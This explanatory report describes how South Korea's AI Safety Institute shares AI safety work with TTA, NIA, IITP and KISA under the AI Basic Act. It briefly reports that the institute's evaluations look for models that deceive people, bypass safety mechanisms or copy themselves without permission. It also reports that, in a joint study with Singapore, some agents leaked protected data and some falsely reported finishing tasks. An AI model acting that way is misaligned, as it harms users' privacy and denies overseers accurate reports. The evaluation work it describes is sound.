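# How the Korea AI Safety Institute divides work with TTA, NIA, IITP and KISA

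## What are these five bodies, and who assigns their work?

The Korea AI Safety Institute is a South Korean public body that evaluates the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and studies policies and technology to reduce them. It opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research institute.

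Korea already had four agencies whose work touched on AI safety. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) sets technical standards and certifies products. The National Information Society Agency (NIA) works on AI policy, data and the use of AI by public bodies. The Institute of Information and Communications Technology Planning and Evaluation (IITP) funds research, and the Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA) handles civilian cybersecurity. The Ministry of Science and ICT oversees all of them and is responsible for the AI Basic Act, Korea's general AI law, which has been in force since 22 January 2026. The Act has an article on the institute but none devoted to the four older agencies, so much of the division of work depends on older laws and the ministry's decisions.

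### The institute

The institute has a director, a support office and three working sections. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* lists the sections' tasks. The policy and international section studies AI safety policy, works with foreign safety institutes and deals with AI risks to national security. The framework section classifies risks, develops methods for measuring them and carries out safety evaluations, which test a model or AI service for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in its safeguards. The research section plans and conducts fundamental research.

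The Korea AI Safety Institute concentrates its evaluations on risks that it thinks need managing at national level. Its *AI Safety Assessment* gives examples such as models that could help someone produce chemical or biological weapons and models that could get around human oversight.

The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Vision & Mission* also lists work beyond testing: advising companies, providing expertise for safety standards, assessing the effects of AI on the economy and employment, and representing Korea in dealings with foreign institutes. Some of this work is close to what the older agencies do. Standards are TTA's main business, and NIA has long studied the social effects of digital technology. But the list is the institute's description of itself, and does not by itself show that a law or the ministry has given the institute sole charge of any of these tasks.

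The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters at its opening, "We will be a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency," according to Asia Business Daily. Kim said the aim was to remove obstacles for Korean AI companies abroad. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that the country has no single supervisory authority for AI and that the science minister coordinates AI policy, enforces the Act and operates the institute. The ministry has promised businesses a year's grace before it imposes fines, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

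ETRI had sent eight people to the institute by opening day, and the plan was to reach 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually. Asia Business Daily compared this with about 130 at the British institute and linked the staff shortage to the Korean institute's status as an ETRI affiliate.

### The four older agencies

TTA is an association whose legal basis is the Framework Act on Broadcasting Communications Development. Companies and other members write technical standards through it, and its laboratories test and certify information and communications products, now including AI. The ministry supervises it, but TTA is not a government office.

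NIA is a public agency under the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. It carries out policy research and digital projects for the government and answers mainly to the ministry. It also serves as the AI Policy Center under the AI Basic Act.

IITP plans the ministry's research programmes in information and communications technology, selects the projects and reviews the results. In 2019 it became an affiliate of the National Research Foundation, the country's general research funder. IITP mostly pays others to do research, so it influences AI safety through the projects it chooses and the conditions it sets for them.

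KISA's legal basis is the Act on Promotion of Information and Communications Network Utilization and Information Protection, Korea's main law on network security. KISA responds to attacks on private companies and helps them protect their systems. The ministry oversees this work, while the National Intelligence Service leads security for government networks.

### Why the government created a new body

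At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which Korea co-hosted with Britain, the Korean government formally announced that it would create an AI safety institute. Leaders at the summit also adopted a statement of intent on AI safety science, which encouraged governments to create or expand public bodies for this work. Korea could therefore have met the commitment by enlarging an agency it already had.

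Other countries had set up their AI safety institutes differently. *Global AI Safety Institutes* (Yoo, Noh and colleagues, 2024) compared them for the Software Policy and Research Institute, a Korean policy institute, two months before Korea's opened. Britain created a new organisation inside its science ministry. The research team reported directly to the minister, and the organisation had about 100 staff in total by January 2024. The United States placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, and attached a consortium of more than 200 members. Japan used the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which already ran a security centre and a scheme for certifying the security of IT products. A committee of ministries, with the Cabinet Office as its secretariat, was to meet two or three times a year to coordinate the institute's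 work.

Korea has rough equivalents of the bodies that the United States and Japan chose as hosts. TTA is the closest to a standards body, and KISA has much in common with the Japanese agency's security centre, but Korea chose a research institute instead. Yoo and colleagues recommended that the new body develop safety tests, basic technology, policy and international standards. They also called for a legal basis that would define its functions and let it recruit from the private sector. They wanted certification companies, standards bodies and regulators to build a safety "ecosystem" together, but they did not propose how to split the work between the institute and TTA, NIA, IITP and KISA.

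On 18 October 2024, the ministry presented the government's plan to the Information and Communication Strategy Committee, a 25-member body that includes the Prime Minister. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* sets out three goals: better scientific understanding of AI safety, better safety policy, and help for Korean companies in making their AI safe. The plan also refers to an in-depth analysis of the "roles and characteristics" of safety institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan, which officials had visited. An advisory committee and a preparatory committee then worked out the Korean institute's functions. Because the analysis covered foreign institutes, it is not evidence that the government had compared the new institute's tasks with those of its own agencies.

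The government most likely created a new body because no existing agency was clearly responsible for two jobs. Korea needed a counterpart to the foreign institutes, which were about to form an international network, and it needed people to test advanced models for dangers such as help with weapons or loss of human control. Neither job was the main purpose of any of the four older agencies. The October plan does not explain why the government passed over them, so this is an inference from the goals and the timing.

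### What the AI Basic Act assigns

The Ministry of Science and ICT opened the institute before the AI Basic Act gave it a statutory basis. The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the opening. It became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect a year later. The ministry's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), an announcement issued the day the Act passed, describes the institute and the national AI committee as part of the new system for promoting AI. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, introduces the Act as a law that "establishes an AI safety research institute", although the institute was already open.

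The main provisions are in the Act's second chapter, whose contents the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) publishes in English. Articles 7 and 8 deal with the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, Article 11 with the AI Policy Center and Article 12 with the institute. Cooley describes the center as responsible for the strategic development of the AI industry and for international cooperation, and the institute as a body with evaluation tasks. Both work internationally, the center on AI policy and industry in general and the institute on safety.

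Other articles create work without naming an agency in their titles. Article 14 concerns AI standards, which is TTA's field. Article 30 concerns support for verifying and certifying the "safety and trustworthiness" of AI, and Article 32 covers the duty of businesses to ensure safety. Because Article 30 pairs safety with trustworthiness, it is harder to infer from the wording alone who should do what. Yoo, Noh and Cho write in *Definition and Scope of AI Safety* that people use "AI safety", "trustworthiness", "robustness" and "responsible AI" loosely and often interchangeably. Noh and Cho had by then moved to the institute, so this criticism comes partly from its own staff.

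Article 39 is the general provision for assigning work to other bodies. Its title distinguishes the *delegation* of authority from the *entrustment* of tasks. In Korean administrative law, delegation normally transfers a power to a subordinate office or a local government, while entrustment transfers a task to a body outside that chain of command, such as a public corporation or an association. Entrustment therefore matters most for agencies like TTA, NIA and KISA.

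The enforcement decree, which fills in the details of the Act, can also name a body directly, including one outside the five. In May 2026 the ministry published a draft amendment, due to take effect on 21 July, about AI products that public bodies must consider first when buying. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's briefing *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the Korea AI Promotion Association, an industry body, would confirm that a product uses AI. The ministry could add further products by notice. The confirmation would not cover safety, but it would give another organisation an official role in checking AI products.

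The table separates assignments in law from the institute's own claims and from inferences.

| Task | Responsible body | Source of the assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating AI safety | The institute | Law: AI Basic Act, Article 12, as summarised by Cooley |
| Advising companies; assessing AI's effects on the economy and jobs; representing Korea among safety institutes | The institute | Its own account: Korea AI Safety Institute |
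| Supporting national AI policy | NIA, as AI Policy Center | Law: AI Basic Act, Article 11, and NIA's designation |
| Setting technical standards for AI | TTA | Inferred from its general standards role; Article 14 covers AI standards |
| Certifying AI products | TTA | Inferred from its activities; Article 30 covers support for certification |
| Funding and reviewing AI safety research | IITP | Inferred from its general role in the ministry's research programmes |
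| Protecting private-sector AI services from attack | KISA | Inferred from its general role in civilian cybersecurity |
| Confirming AI products for public purchasing | Korea AI Promotion Association | Draft decree of May 2026: Shin & Kim |

The AI Basic Act creates roles for only two of the five bodies, the institute and NIA. TTA, IITP and KISA work on AI under their general mandates. This can work well, but it means that two agencies may each have a sound legal reason to work on the same AI system.

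### How the government coordinates them

The ministry is the most direct link between the five bodies, because it oversees all of them and can decide which is responsible for a task without new legislation. But other ministries and the intelligence service have their own AI programmes, and coordination with them happens at the presidential level.

The Presidential Council on National AI Strategy has the power to coordinate AI policies and projects between ministries and to check whether ministries carry them out. It replaced an earlier National AI Committee under a presidential decree of 4 September 2025. Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) compares the two bodies and describes these powers as new. It also reports that membership rose from 45 to 50 and that the ministers of defence, health, environment, labour and small business joined. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI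 Safety Policy* mentions work with the earlier committee's Safety and Trust Subcommittee on policy development and coordination.

In February 2026 the council (also called the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee in English) and the ministry issued a national action plan for 2026–2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). The plan contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, and each recommendation has a lead ministry or agency. The science ministry leads 121 recommendations, far more than any other body, and the National Intelligence Service leads ten. About four fifths of the recommendations have deadlines in 2026.

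Tasks 9 to 11 deal with AI and security, and they show how the plan distributes responsibility:

- Under task 9, the ministry and the intelligence service are to run a trial in which ethical hackers legally search for flaws in networks and digital products. By the end of 2026 they are also to designate a specialist agency to manage the reporting and disclosure of such flaws.
- Task 10 gives the ministry until the end of 2026 to set up a private-sector centre for sharing information about AI security threats and a system for continuously checking Korea's own AI models. With the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, it must also prepare measures against AI agents that malfunction or misuse their permissions.
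- Under task 11, the intelligence service is to build a system for red-teaming AI in the public sector, meaning deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave. The deadline is mid-2027, and the ministry, the privacy regulator and private security companies are to take part. The service also leads work on the risk that AI could help someone obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

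These recommendations name ministries and national authorities but not the agencies that would do the work. For example, the continuous checking of Korean models could fall to the institute as safety evaluation, to TTA as product testing or to KISA as security work. Task 11 also overlaps with the institute's work, because it puts the intelligence service in charge of preparing for weapons risks, which the institute gives as an example of what it should evaluate.

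The AI Safety Consortium is more voluntary. Twenty-four companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum of understanding on the institute's opening day, with the institute as the hub. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* lists the joint work they planned: developing and trying out safety frameworks, studying how to respond to international rules, and technical cooperation. The 2024 membership list includes units of TTA, NIA and IITP but not KISA, though KISA may well cooperate with the institute by other means.

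The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Collaboration* proposes a framework in which the consortium would give the government information and technical and policy advice, and the government would give the consortium policy direction. The consortium would also exchange research with the international network of safety institutes and work towards compatible evaluation methods. The institute's page on the consortium has no current membership list and no finished research, so there is little basis for judging whether the arrangement has changed how TTA, NIA and IITP plan their own work.

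## Who tests an AI system, the institute or TTA?

Both the institute and TTA test AI systems. The institute looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, mainly in the large models that many services run on. TTA checks whether a product, service or organisation meets published requirements, and issues a certificate if it does. A company needs neither body's approval to launch an ordinary AI service. The compulsory safety duties in Article 32 of the AI Basic Act apply only to the most powerful systems, and developers report on them to the science minister.

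### TTA's certification

TTA runs its scheme, the Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT), with the ministry. One certificate went to Monster, an AI interview service from the Korean company Muhayu. According to Venture Square's *Muhayu 'Monster' acquires AI reliability check and certification 1.0*, the examiners consider how the applicant manages risk and governs its technology, and whether the system is safe, secure, explainable, fair, transparent and robust. This is much broader than a search for dangerous abilities. An interview service with no such abilities could still fail on fairness if it marked people down for their accent.

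TTA also certifies organisations. On 15 May 2026 it certified the "AI governance" system of the Gyeonggi provincial government, the first certificate in that category, Digital Today reported. TTA judged the province against ISO/IEC 38507:2022, an international standard on how organisations adopt and use AI. The province had given its governor final responsibility for AI. The certificate is evidence of how the province makes decisions, but not of how a particular model responds to a dangerous request.

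CAT is voluntary. Article 30 of the Act lets the ministry support certification that organisations choose to undertake. Businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, must try to obtain certification beforehand, but do not have to succeed. Public bodies must give certified products priority when they use high-impact AI, so a certificate can help a company win government customers.

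Developers can prepare by using TTA's published guides and standards. The "trustworthy AI" development guides cover particular sectors; three appeared in 2022 and three more in 2023. The 2023 guide for general use contains 67 verification items. On 6 December 2023 the ministry and TTA issued Korea's first industry standard on AI trustworthiness, based on the guides and the ministry's 2020 ethics standards. Shin & Kim say its requirements cover a system's whole life, from planning the service and collecting data to deployment and monitoring. It is a "group standard", which an industry body adopts separately from national and international standards.

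In 2026 TTA reorganised its three technical divisions into four specialised institutes. Digital Today describes their work:

- The AI Communications Convergence Institute tests combinations of AI and networks, including 6G, mobility and AI that runs on a user's device.
- The AI Foundational Technology Institute certifies the reliability of AI models and services, including agents (AI that carries out tasks by itself) and AI in physical machines. It also tests Korean AI chips and measures the performance of data centres.
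- The AX and Software Institute helps industries and regions adopt AI.
- The Information Protection and Safety Institute works on preventing hacking, disasters and leaks of personal data, and on certifying blockchain-based financial security.

TTA's AI Foundational Technology Institute is the closer match to the Korea AI Safety Institute, because it certifies models as well as finished services. TTA's Information Protection and Safety Institute is not the counterpart, despite its name. TTA said the reorganisation would strengthen its ability to verify AI "safety and reliability", so it sees safety as partly its own job.

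### The institute's safety evaluation

For each risk it has chosen, the Korea AI Safety Institute works with companies and universities to develop indicators, criteria and methods for testing. It also builds the test datasets and software. One of these risks is loss of human oversight, and the institute's examples include a model that deceives people, bypasses safety mechanisms or copies itself without permission.

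A reporter who visited the institute for an October 2026 article, 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, found staff testing recent Korean and foreign models for abilities relevant to cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action. The article also covers Selectstar, a private company that tests the AI services businesses use. It designs a separate evaluation for each client and red-teams the service to find weaknesses.

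The institute is changing its test methods as AI systems do more than answer questions. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, described the change in ZDNet Korea's *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026), an interview for the institute's second anniversary. A fixed list of questions shows little about how an agent will behave, so evaluators have to put it in a virtual environment, give it tools and watch it work through a whole task. These tests take longer, and evaluators must repeat them. Kim also argued that Korea needs more than foreign scores, because the same model's answers can be more or less safe in Korean than in English.

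In a joint study, the Korea AI Safety Institute and Singapore's AI safety institute gave agents normal instructions and checked whether they leaked sensitive data while carrying them out. Some agents looked up, passed on or disclosed information they should have protected. ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026) reports that agents that were good at their tasks were not reliably careful with data, and that some reported finishing a job when they had not used the necessary tools. A test of performance alone would have missed the careless handling of data, and a test that relied on the agents' own reports would have missed the failure to use the tools.

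The institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. It has also evaluated models from the ministry's project to develop Korean foundation models, the large general models that other services run on. Kim said the institute had taken part in assessments at Kakao, a Korean internet company, and at the National Assembly before they deployed AI.

For most of this work, the public has seen little more than the names of the models. In January 2025 Kim said that results would stay confidential, according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*. In May 2026 the institute published its list of 42 models, which gave the subjects of the tests but no scores. On 15 June it released the Singapore study, its first report with detailed figures, but replaced the models' names with letters. Kim then announced a new policy of publishing as much as possible unless the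 company concerned refused, though the institute might still withhold a model's name on request.

This is a real change, but companies can still veto publication. A developer with a poor result has the most reason to do so, so the published results may look better than the full set. ZDNet Korea also reported that some in the industry suspect the earlier secrecy came partly from awkwardness about the gap between Korean models and the leading foreign ones. Some of those Korean models come from the ministry's own project, and the ministry also oversees the institute.

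The institute has no general right to test a model before release. In November 2026, Kim named "model access" as the main unsolved problem, since companies do not offer their models just because the institute wants to evaluate them. Kim hopes to get access through diplomacy and new rules. The institute has also asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could share equipment and test risky systems without endangering others.

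### How the two compare, and where they meet

The table shows the usual differences.

| | The institute's safety evaluation | TTA's certification |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Mainly a model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards | Whether a product, service or organisation meets set requirements |
| Timing | Ideally before release, if the developer gives access; also after release | When a company or public body applies |
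| Output | Findings about risks, which the institute may publish | A certificate, if the applicant passes |
| Legal effect | None by itself; companies and the government decide what to do | No permission to launch; an advantage in some public purchasing |

Kim has said that the institute provides evidence, which the company and the government use to decide whether to release a system or restrict some of its functions.

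The institute and TTA sometimes test the same system. The clearest case is Kanana, Kakao's AI model, which they evaluated together in what they presented as Korea's first AI safety evaluation. This joint evaluation shows that a company need not go through two separate tests, but one case does not establish which body should lead or how they should split the work. More overlap is likely because TTA plans to certify AI agents, which the institute also studies.

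Red teaming is another shared method. The institute can use it to find out whether a model will help with something dangerous, while a certifier can use it to check a claim that a product is secure. The prompts and tools may be much the same, but the institute uses the results to judge how bad the risk is, while a certifier needs a threshold to decide whether the product passes.

International standards could make results easier to share. On 3 November 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a technical specification for testing AI systems. ETRI, which proposed it, says that the work took more than five years. The specification adapts existing software-testing standards to AI. It adds tests of the data used to build a model and of the trained model itself, and tells testers to put most effort into the largest risks. It also describes three kinds of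 test that matter especially for AI:

- bias testing, which looks for unfair results for particular groups;
- adversarial testing, which uses inputs designed to make the model fail;
- drift testing, which checks whether performance gets worse after deployment.

ETRI houses the institute, but a separate ETRI section for standards research led this project. ETRI expects testing bodies to use the specification in conformity assessment, the formal checking of products against requirements. That is closer to TTA's work than to the institute's. The same ETRI researcher is editing a red-teaming standard, ISO/IEC 42119-7, with a target date of December 2027. Until it is finished, the institute and TTA have no international standard in this series for deciding what counts as an adequate red-team test.

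TTA has also compared its requirements with American ones. A document on the website of NIST (2024), the US standards body, links each of the 67 items in TTA's general guide to the relevant parts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. TTA announced a "close alignment" between the two countries' frameworks, and the Korea AI Safety Institute lists that announcement on its news page. The comparison can save a company some work because it shows which evidence might serve both frameworks. But an American customer or regulator might not accept a Korean certificate, and the comparison covers trustworthiness in general, not tests for help with weapons or loss of control.

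### The safety duties in Article 32

Article 32 is the part of the AI Basic Act closest to the institute's subject, but it gives the main work to the developer. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science minister. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) lists three conditions, all of which a system must meet before the duties apply:

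- its training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in total;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

In September 2025 the ministry said that no model in Korea or abroad had reached the threshold, though it expected some to do so (Asia Economy). Critics doubt that computing power is the right measure. At a government seminar in October 2026, Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued that the Act's current categories cannot manage the risks of the most advanced models well enough (inews24, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"*). One bill before the National Assembly would let the state designate and manage high-risk models directly. It is one of nine amendments that members proposed in about six weeks (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법'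 개정안 10여건*).

The ministry must set out the practical details in a binding notice. It published a draft in July 2026. The fullest account of the draft comes from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group that opposes its timing and whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. According to BSA (2026), the draft covers the original developer and any business that makes a "substantial modification" bringing a system within the three conditions. All computing for training counts towards the threshold, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), but a company may leave out computing that did not substantially improve performance.

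This could matter to companies that only adapt other people's models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, and a customer fine-tunes it with another 0.2 × 10²⁵, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶. If the system also met the other two conditions and the change counted as substantial, the customer would take on all the duties and the original developer would have none. BSA objects that the customer may know nothing about how the developer trained the model, and wants the customer's duties to cover only the risks created by its own changes. This criticism seems fair, since a company cannot properly assess training data it has never seen.

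The draft would also give a company 24 hours after learning of an accident to tell the ministry. The company would then have seven days from that first report to describe its immediate response, and 15 days to report the cause, the damage and its plan to prevent a repeat. An earlier draft, which Baker Botts summarises, allowed seven days after a serious incident. It also required companies to submit safety results three months after the ministry confirmed that a system was covered, within a month of a major change or new risk, and every year after that.

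BSA asked the ministry on 24 August to postpone the notice until a working group that has been reviewing the Act since March finishes its work. It argued that companies would otherwise build procedures for rules that might soon change. Busan Ilbo (2026) reported on 29 October, in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, that the Federation of Korean Industries, a domestic business group, had instead asked the ministry to finish the notice quickly because companies cannot tell what to prepare. The ministry had not issued the notice by that date. The duties in the Act and its decree are already in force, but companies lack the final rules on how to carry them out.

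It is also unclear who will do the technical review. The submissions and accident reports go to the minister, and BSA's detailed account of the draft mentions no role for the institute or TTA. The ministry will probably ask the institute for advice because it has the most relevant expertise, but the notice does not assign it that role.

### An example: launching a chatbot

A Korean online shop might pay for access to another company's large model and connect it to its website as a chatbot that answers customers' questions. The shop would count as an AI business under the Act, even though it did not build the model. A legal column, 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, uses almost the same example to explain who counts as an AI business.

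The shop must first consider whether the chatbot is high-impact AI. A bot that explains how to return shoes probably is not. One that also decided who could buy on credit might be, and the shop could ask the ministry for an official decision. For general questions, it could use the help desk that the Korea Software Industry Association runs for the ministry. The desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, 212 of them about the duty to tell people about AI, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (ETNews, 2026).

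Next, the shop should check Article 32. If it only sends customers' questions to the model and does no training, it would not be responsible for the model's safety duties under the draft notice, though the model's developer might be. If the shop fine-tunes the model, it needs to find out how much computing the developer has already used and whether its own changes could make the system meet the three conditions.

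Before the launch, the shop must prepare to tell customers that they are dealing with AI and to label what the chatbot generates, unless an exception applies. It doesn't have to go to the institute or TTA for any of this. If the chatbot were high-impact, the shop would also need a plan to protect users, a way for people to supervise the chatbot and intervene, and records of its safety measures. Cooley adds that the shop would have to try to assess the effects on basic rights before adding the AI to its service.

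Any outside testing would then be the shop's choice. It could hire a private company to red-team the chatbot, ask the institute about an evaluation, or apply to TTA for certification. The law sets no order, but it would make sense to test for dangerous behaviour before seeking certification, since fixes might change the product TTA examines. The institute may have little reason to test a small shop's chatbot when another company controls the underlying model. If the shop wanted to sell the chatbot to public bodies, it could separately ask the Korea AI Promotion Association to confirm it as an AI product.

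If the shop used all three testers, they could easily repeat some of each other's work. Each might try to make the chatbot reveal customers' data, produce harmful answers in Korean or ignore its instructions. The shop might also have to describe its risk management in several formats. Other work would overlap little. Testing whether the underlying model can help with biological weapons gives little information about whether the shop handles complaints fairly, and TTA's review of the shop's procedures could not replace that test.

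Kim responded to worries about repeated testing by saying that evaluation in Korea "must not add one more burden" for companies. In the November ZDNet Korea interview, Kim proposed aligning methods with other countries so that they accept Korean results. This would help a company that sells abroad, but it does not settle whether TTA and the institute would accept each other's results in Korea. Kim also said that the institute cannot do every safety evaluation and that specialist firms should take on particular fields, because testing whether an AI system helps with dangerous chemicals requires different skills from testing whether it is addictive for teenagers. The institute would help those firms reach an international standard. The shop would probably go to a private tester for its chatbot, while the institute concentrated on the underlying model.

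## Who shapes AI safety policy, and who pays for the research?

The ministry makes most AI safety policy and pays for much of the research. NIA advises it on AI policy in general, and the institute advises it on safety. IITP runs the competitions through which universities, companies and research institutes win grants. The institute also has its own budget, which lawmakers criticised as too small in autumn 2026.

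### NIA as AI Policy Center

Article 11 of the AI Basic Act lets the science minister designate an AI Policy Center, and the ministry gave NIA the role under the enforcement decree. The center helps prepare national AI plans, studies how AI affects society, the economy and daily life, and researches AI law and policy.

NIA's leaders have talked mostly about getting public bodies to use AI. In a New Year address for 2026, then-president Hwang Jong-seong called the 331 public institutions the decisive battleground of the AI era, DigitalToday reported. NIA had opened a support centre for them in 2025. Hwang promised to help them choose tasks for AI and to refine "safety and security standards and guidelines" so that worries about rules and responsibility would not hold them back. NIA therefore does its own safety work, but mainly to make adoption easier.

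Hwang's successor as NIA president is Kim Hyeong-cheol, whose term runs until March 2029. Kim once worked at ETRI and IITP and led the Software Policy and Research Institute, which compared foreign safety institutes in 2024. In an inaugural speech covered by DigitalToday, Kim promised to carry out the AI Policy Center role faithfully and to open up more public data for use by AI agents. The data pledge builds on NIA's earlier work, which includes AI Hub, a website that supplies developers with training data. The AI Safety Institute also builds datasets, but uses them to test models. Both presidents set out broad aims for NIA in their speeches, but neither, as reported, explained how it would share safety policy work with the AI Safety Institute.

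NIA also works on high-impact AI, such as systems used in hiring, lending, health care and education. Businesses need guidance on the rules and help with impact assessments, and the government needs a way to check compliance. At a parliamentary audit on 15 October 2026, the lawmaker Kim Seon-min disclosed that all eight NIA employees assigned to this work also had other duties. According to *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직* (최, 2026), NIA's plan put the work at about 30%. If that means 30% of each person's time, NIA has the equivalent of two or three full-time staff for it. Kim Hyeong-cheol said NIA would consider adding staff.

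NIA has no stated role in the new check of AI products for public purchasing. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reported that public bodies have had to consider AI products first since 21 July 2026. Under the draft decree that Shin & Kim describe, the Korea AI Promotion Association confirms that a product uses AI, and the ministry can add products by notice. NIA may still influence what institutions buy, because it helps them decide where to use AI.

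A July 2026 bill, one of the nine that 안 describes, would require public bodies to review security before using AI, control which systems the AI can access and prevent leaks of public data. If it passes, NIA's guidelines will have to cover these duties.

### The institute's policy work

The Korea AI Safety Institute studies AI safety rules in other countries and international organisations, and researches AI ethics and public understanding of AI. It also helps draft and review agreements for international AI summits. Companies can ask it for advice on foreign regulations, evaluations and certificates. The institute plans to collect and share information about accidents, the risks of particular models and good ways to reduce those risks.

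On 12 November 2026 the ministry and the institute launched a group of 80 volunteers from the public who report errors and dangers they find in AI services. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its research and passes them to the companies concerned. It hopes to open an AI safety portal in early 2027, where anyone could report a problem and get information or a referral to the responsible agency. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, described these plans in the November ZDNet Korea interview. Kim also proposed rules for AI agents that would require a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting important files or spending money, and would require developers to keep records that let investigators trace what an agent did.

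The institute and NIA cover several of the same subjects:

| Subject | NIA | The institute |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of AI on society | Studies effects on society, the economy and daily life, under Article 11 | Says it assesses effects on the economy, society, employment and the environment |
| Law and policy | Researches AI policy in general | Researches safety policy, including foreign rules |
| Advice | Helps public institutions adopt AI | Helps companies with foreign rules, evaluations and certificates |
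| Ethics and public understanding | Trains the public, with extra help for disadvantaged groups | Researches AI ethics and literacy |
| International work | Works with international organisations and developing countries | Works on summit agreements and with foreign safety institutes |

The clearest duplication is between NIA and the institute, which could both study AI's effects on society. If the ministry wanted to know whether AI agents would replace call-centre workers, NIA could study this as an economic question under Article 11, and the institute could study it as part of its impact assessment. It would be sensible for the institute to test what the agents can do and for NIA to study what happens to the workers, but neither the Act nor the institute's description of its work requires this split.

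In October 2026 the ministry started a working group of about 25 people to advise on a master plan for AI safety, due in December. The draft plan has three parts: a national system for managing AI safety, a stronger ability to deal with the most advanced AI, and protection for people who use AI in daily life. The group includes the institute, NIA, TTA, the Korea Information Society Development Institute (a state policy institute), companies and outside experts. According to *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표* (김, 2026), the ministry will consider the group's advice and consult other ministries before it decides. The announcement does not name IITP among the public bodies taking part, although any new research in the plan would probably need its help.

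### How IITP funds research

The details vary between programmes, but a typical IITP project goes through five steps:

1. The ministry sets priorities and proposes a budget, which the National Assembly must approve.
2. IITP's programme managers, who are specialists in particular fields, ask companies, universities and research institutes what research is needed. They turn some of the suggestions into topics for funding.
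3. IITP publishes a call that describes the goals, the money available and who can apply.
4. Outside experts review the applications, and IITP signs agreements with the winners.
5. IITP monitors the projects, and reviewers judge the results at set stages and at the end.

The ministry and IITP influence AI safety most in the first two steps. If no funding call covers better ways to test AI agents, a good team may have nowhere suitable to apply. Some programmes leave more of the choice to applicants. One 2026 programme lets companies plan their own AI research and provides 650 million won over two years for each of 14 projects.

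That programme appears in *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (Kim Don-jeong, 2026), a Korea University presentation on government AI funding. It lists two other IITP programmes for the year. One offers 8.8 billion won over four years to each of four projects on digital twins, which are computer models of factories and other real systems. The other gives smaller companies research vouchers, with 800 million won over two years for each of 22 projects. None of the three is mainly about safety. But they are only three of about 190 AI programmes that the ministry announced for 2026, worth 5.1 trillion won in total, so they do not show how much safety research IITP pays for.

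If the digital-twin sums cover all four years, that programme costs an average of 8.8 billion won a year, about as much as the institute's entire 2026 budget of 8.9 billion won.

ETRI has long carried out research with IITP grants. It is less clear whether the AI Safety Institute has grants of its own, or whether its staff help IITP plan calls for proposals. Their advice would make sense, since evaluators know which risks they cannot yet measure. But if the institute also wanted to apply for funding, IITP would have to exclude the staff who helped plan a call from competing for it.

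A grant pays for a particular project and ends with it, while a core budget can also pay for permanent staff, computers and unplanned urgent work. The difference matters for an evaluator, which may need to test a new model within weeks, because a call for research proposals can take months.

The government is abolishing the project-based system, under which state research institutes had to win projects to cover part of their costs, including salaries. This could make ETRI less dependent on grants from bodies such as IITP. At an audit on 20 October 2026, lawmakers complained that researchers had seen little practical help with the change. A ministry official, Kim Seong-su, admitted that the ministry had probably not consulted them enough, according to 정 (2026), in *'더도 말고 덜도 말고 딱 알맞은⋯' 정책 찾아야*.

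### The institute's budget, staff and computers

The most detailed figures on the institute's resources come from Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, who obtained them from the ministry and the institute. 김 (2026) reported them on 28 September in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*. Six of the seven people in the institute's evaluation office tested models, and the other worked on law and standards.

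These six evaluators had five servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run large AI models. The institute rented two of the servers from a private cloud company. Lee's office argued that this was too little to properly test models without safeguards or models with trillions of parameters, the internal numbers that a model learns in training. A model with more parameters needs more computing power to run.

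Lee's office also compared Korea with three other countries:

| Country | Current staff | Planned staff | Budget, in billion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 6 technical evaluators | – | 8.9 |
| United States | 34 | 80 | about 23.2 |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, later about 200 | more than 80 |
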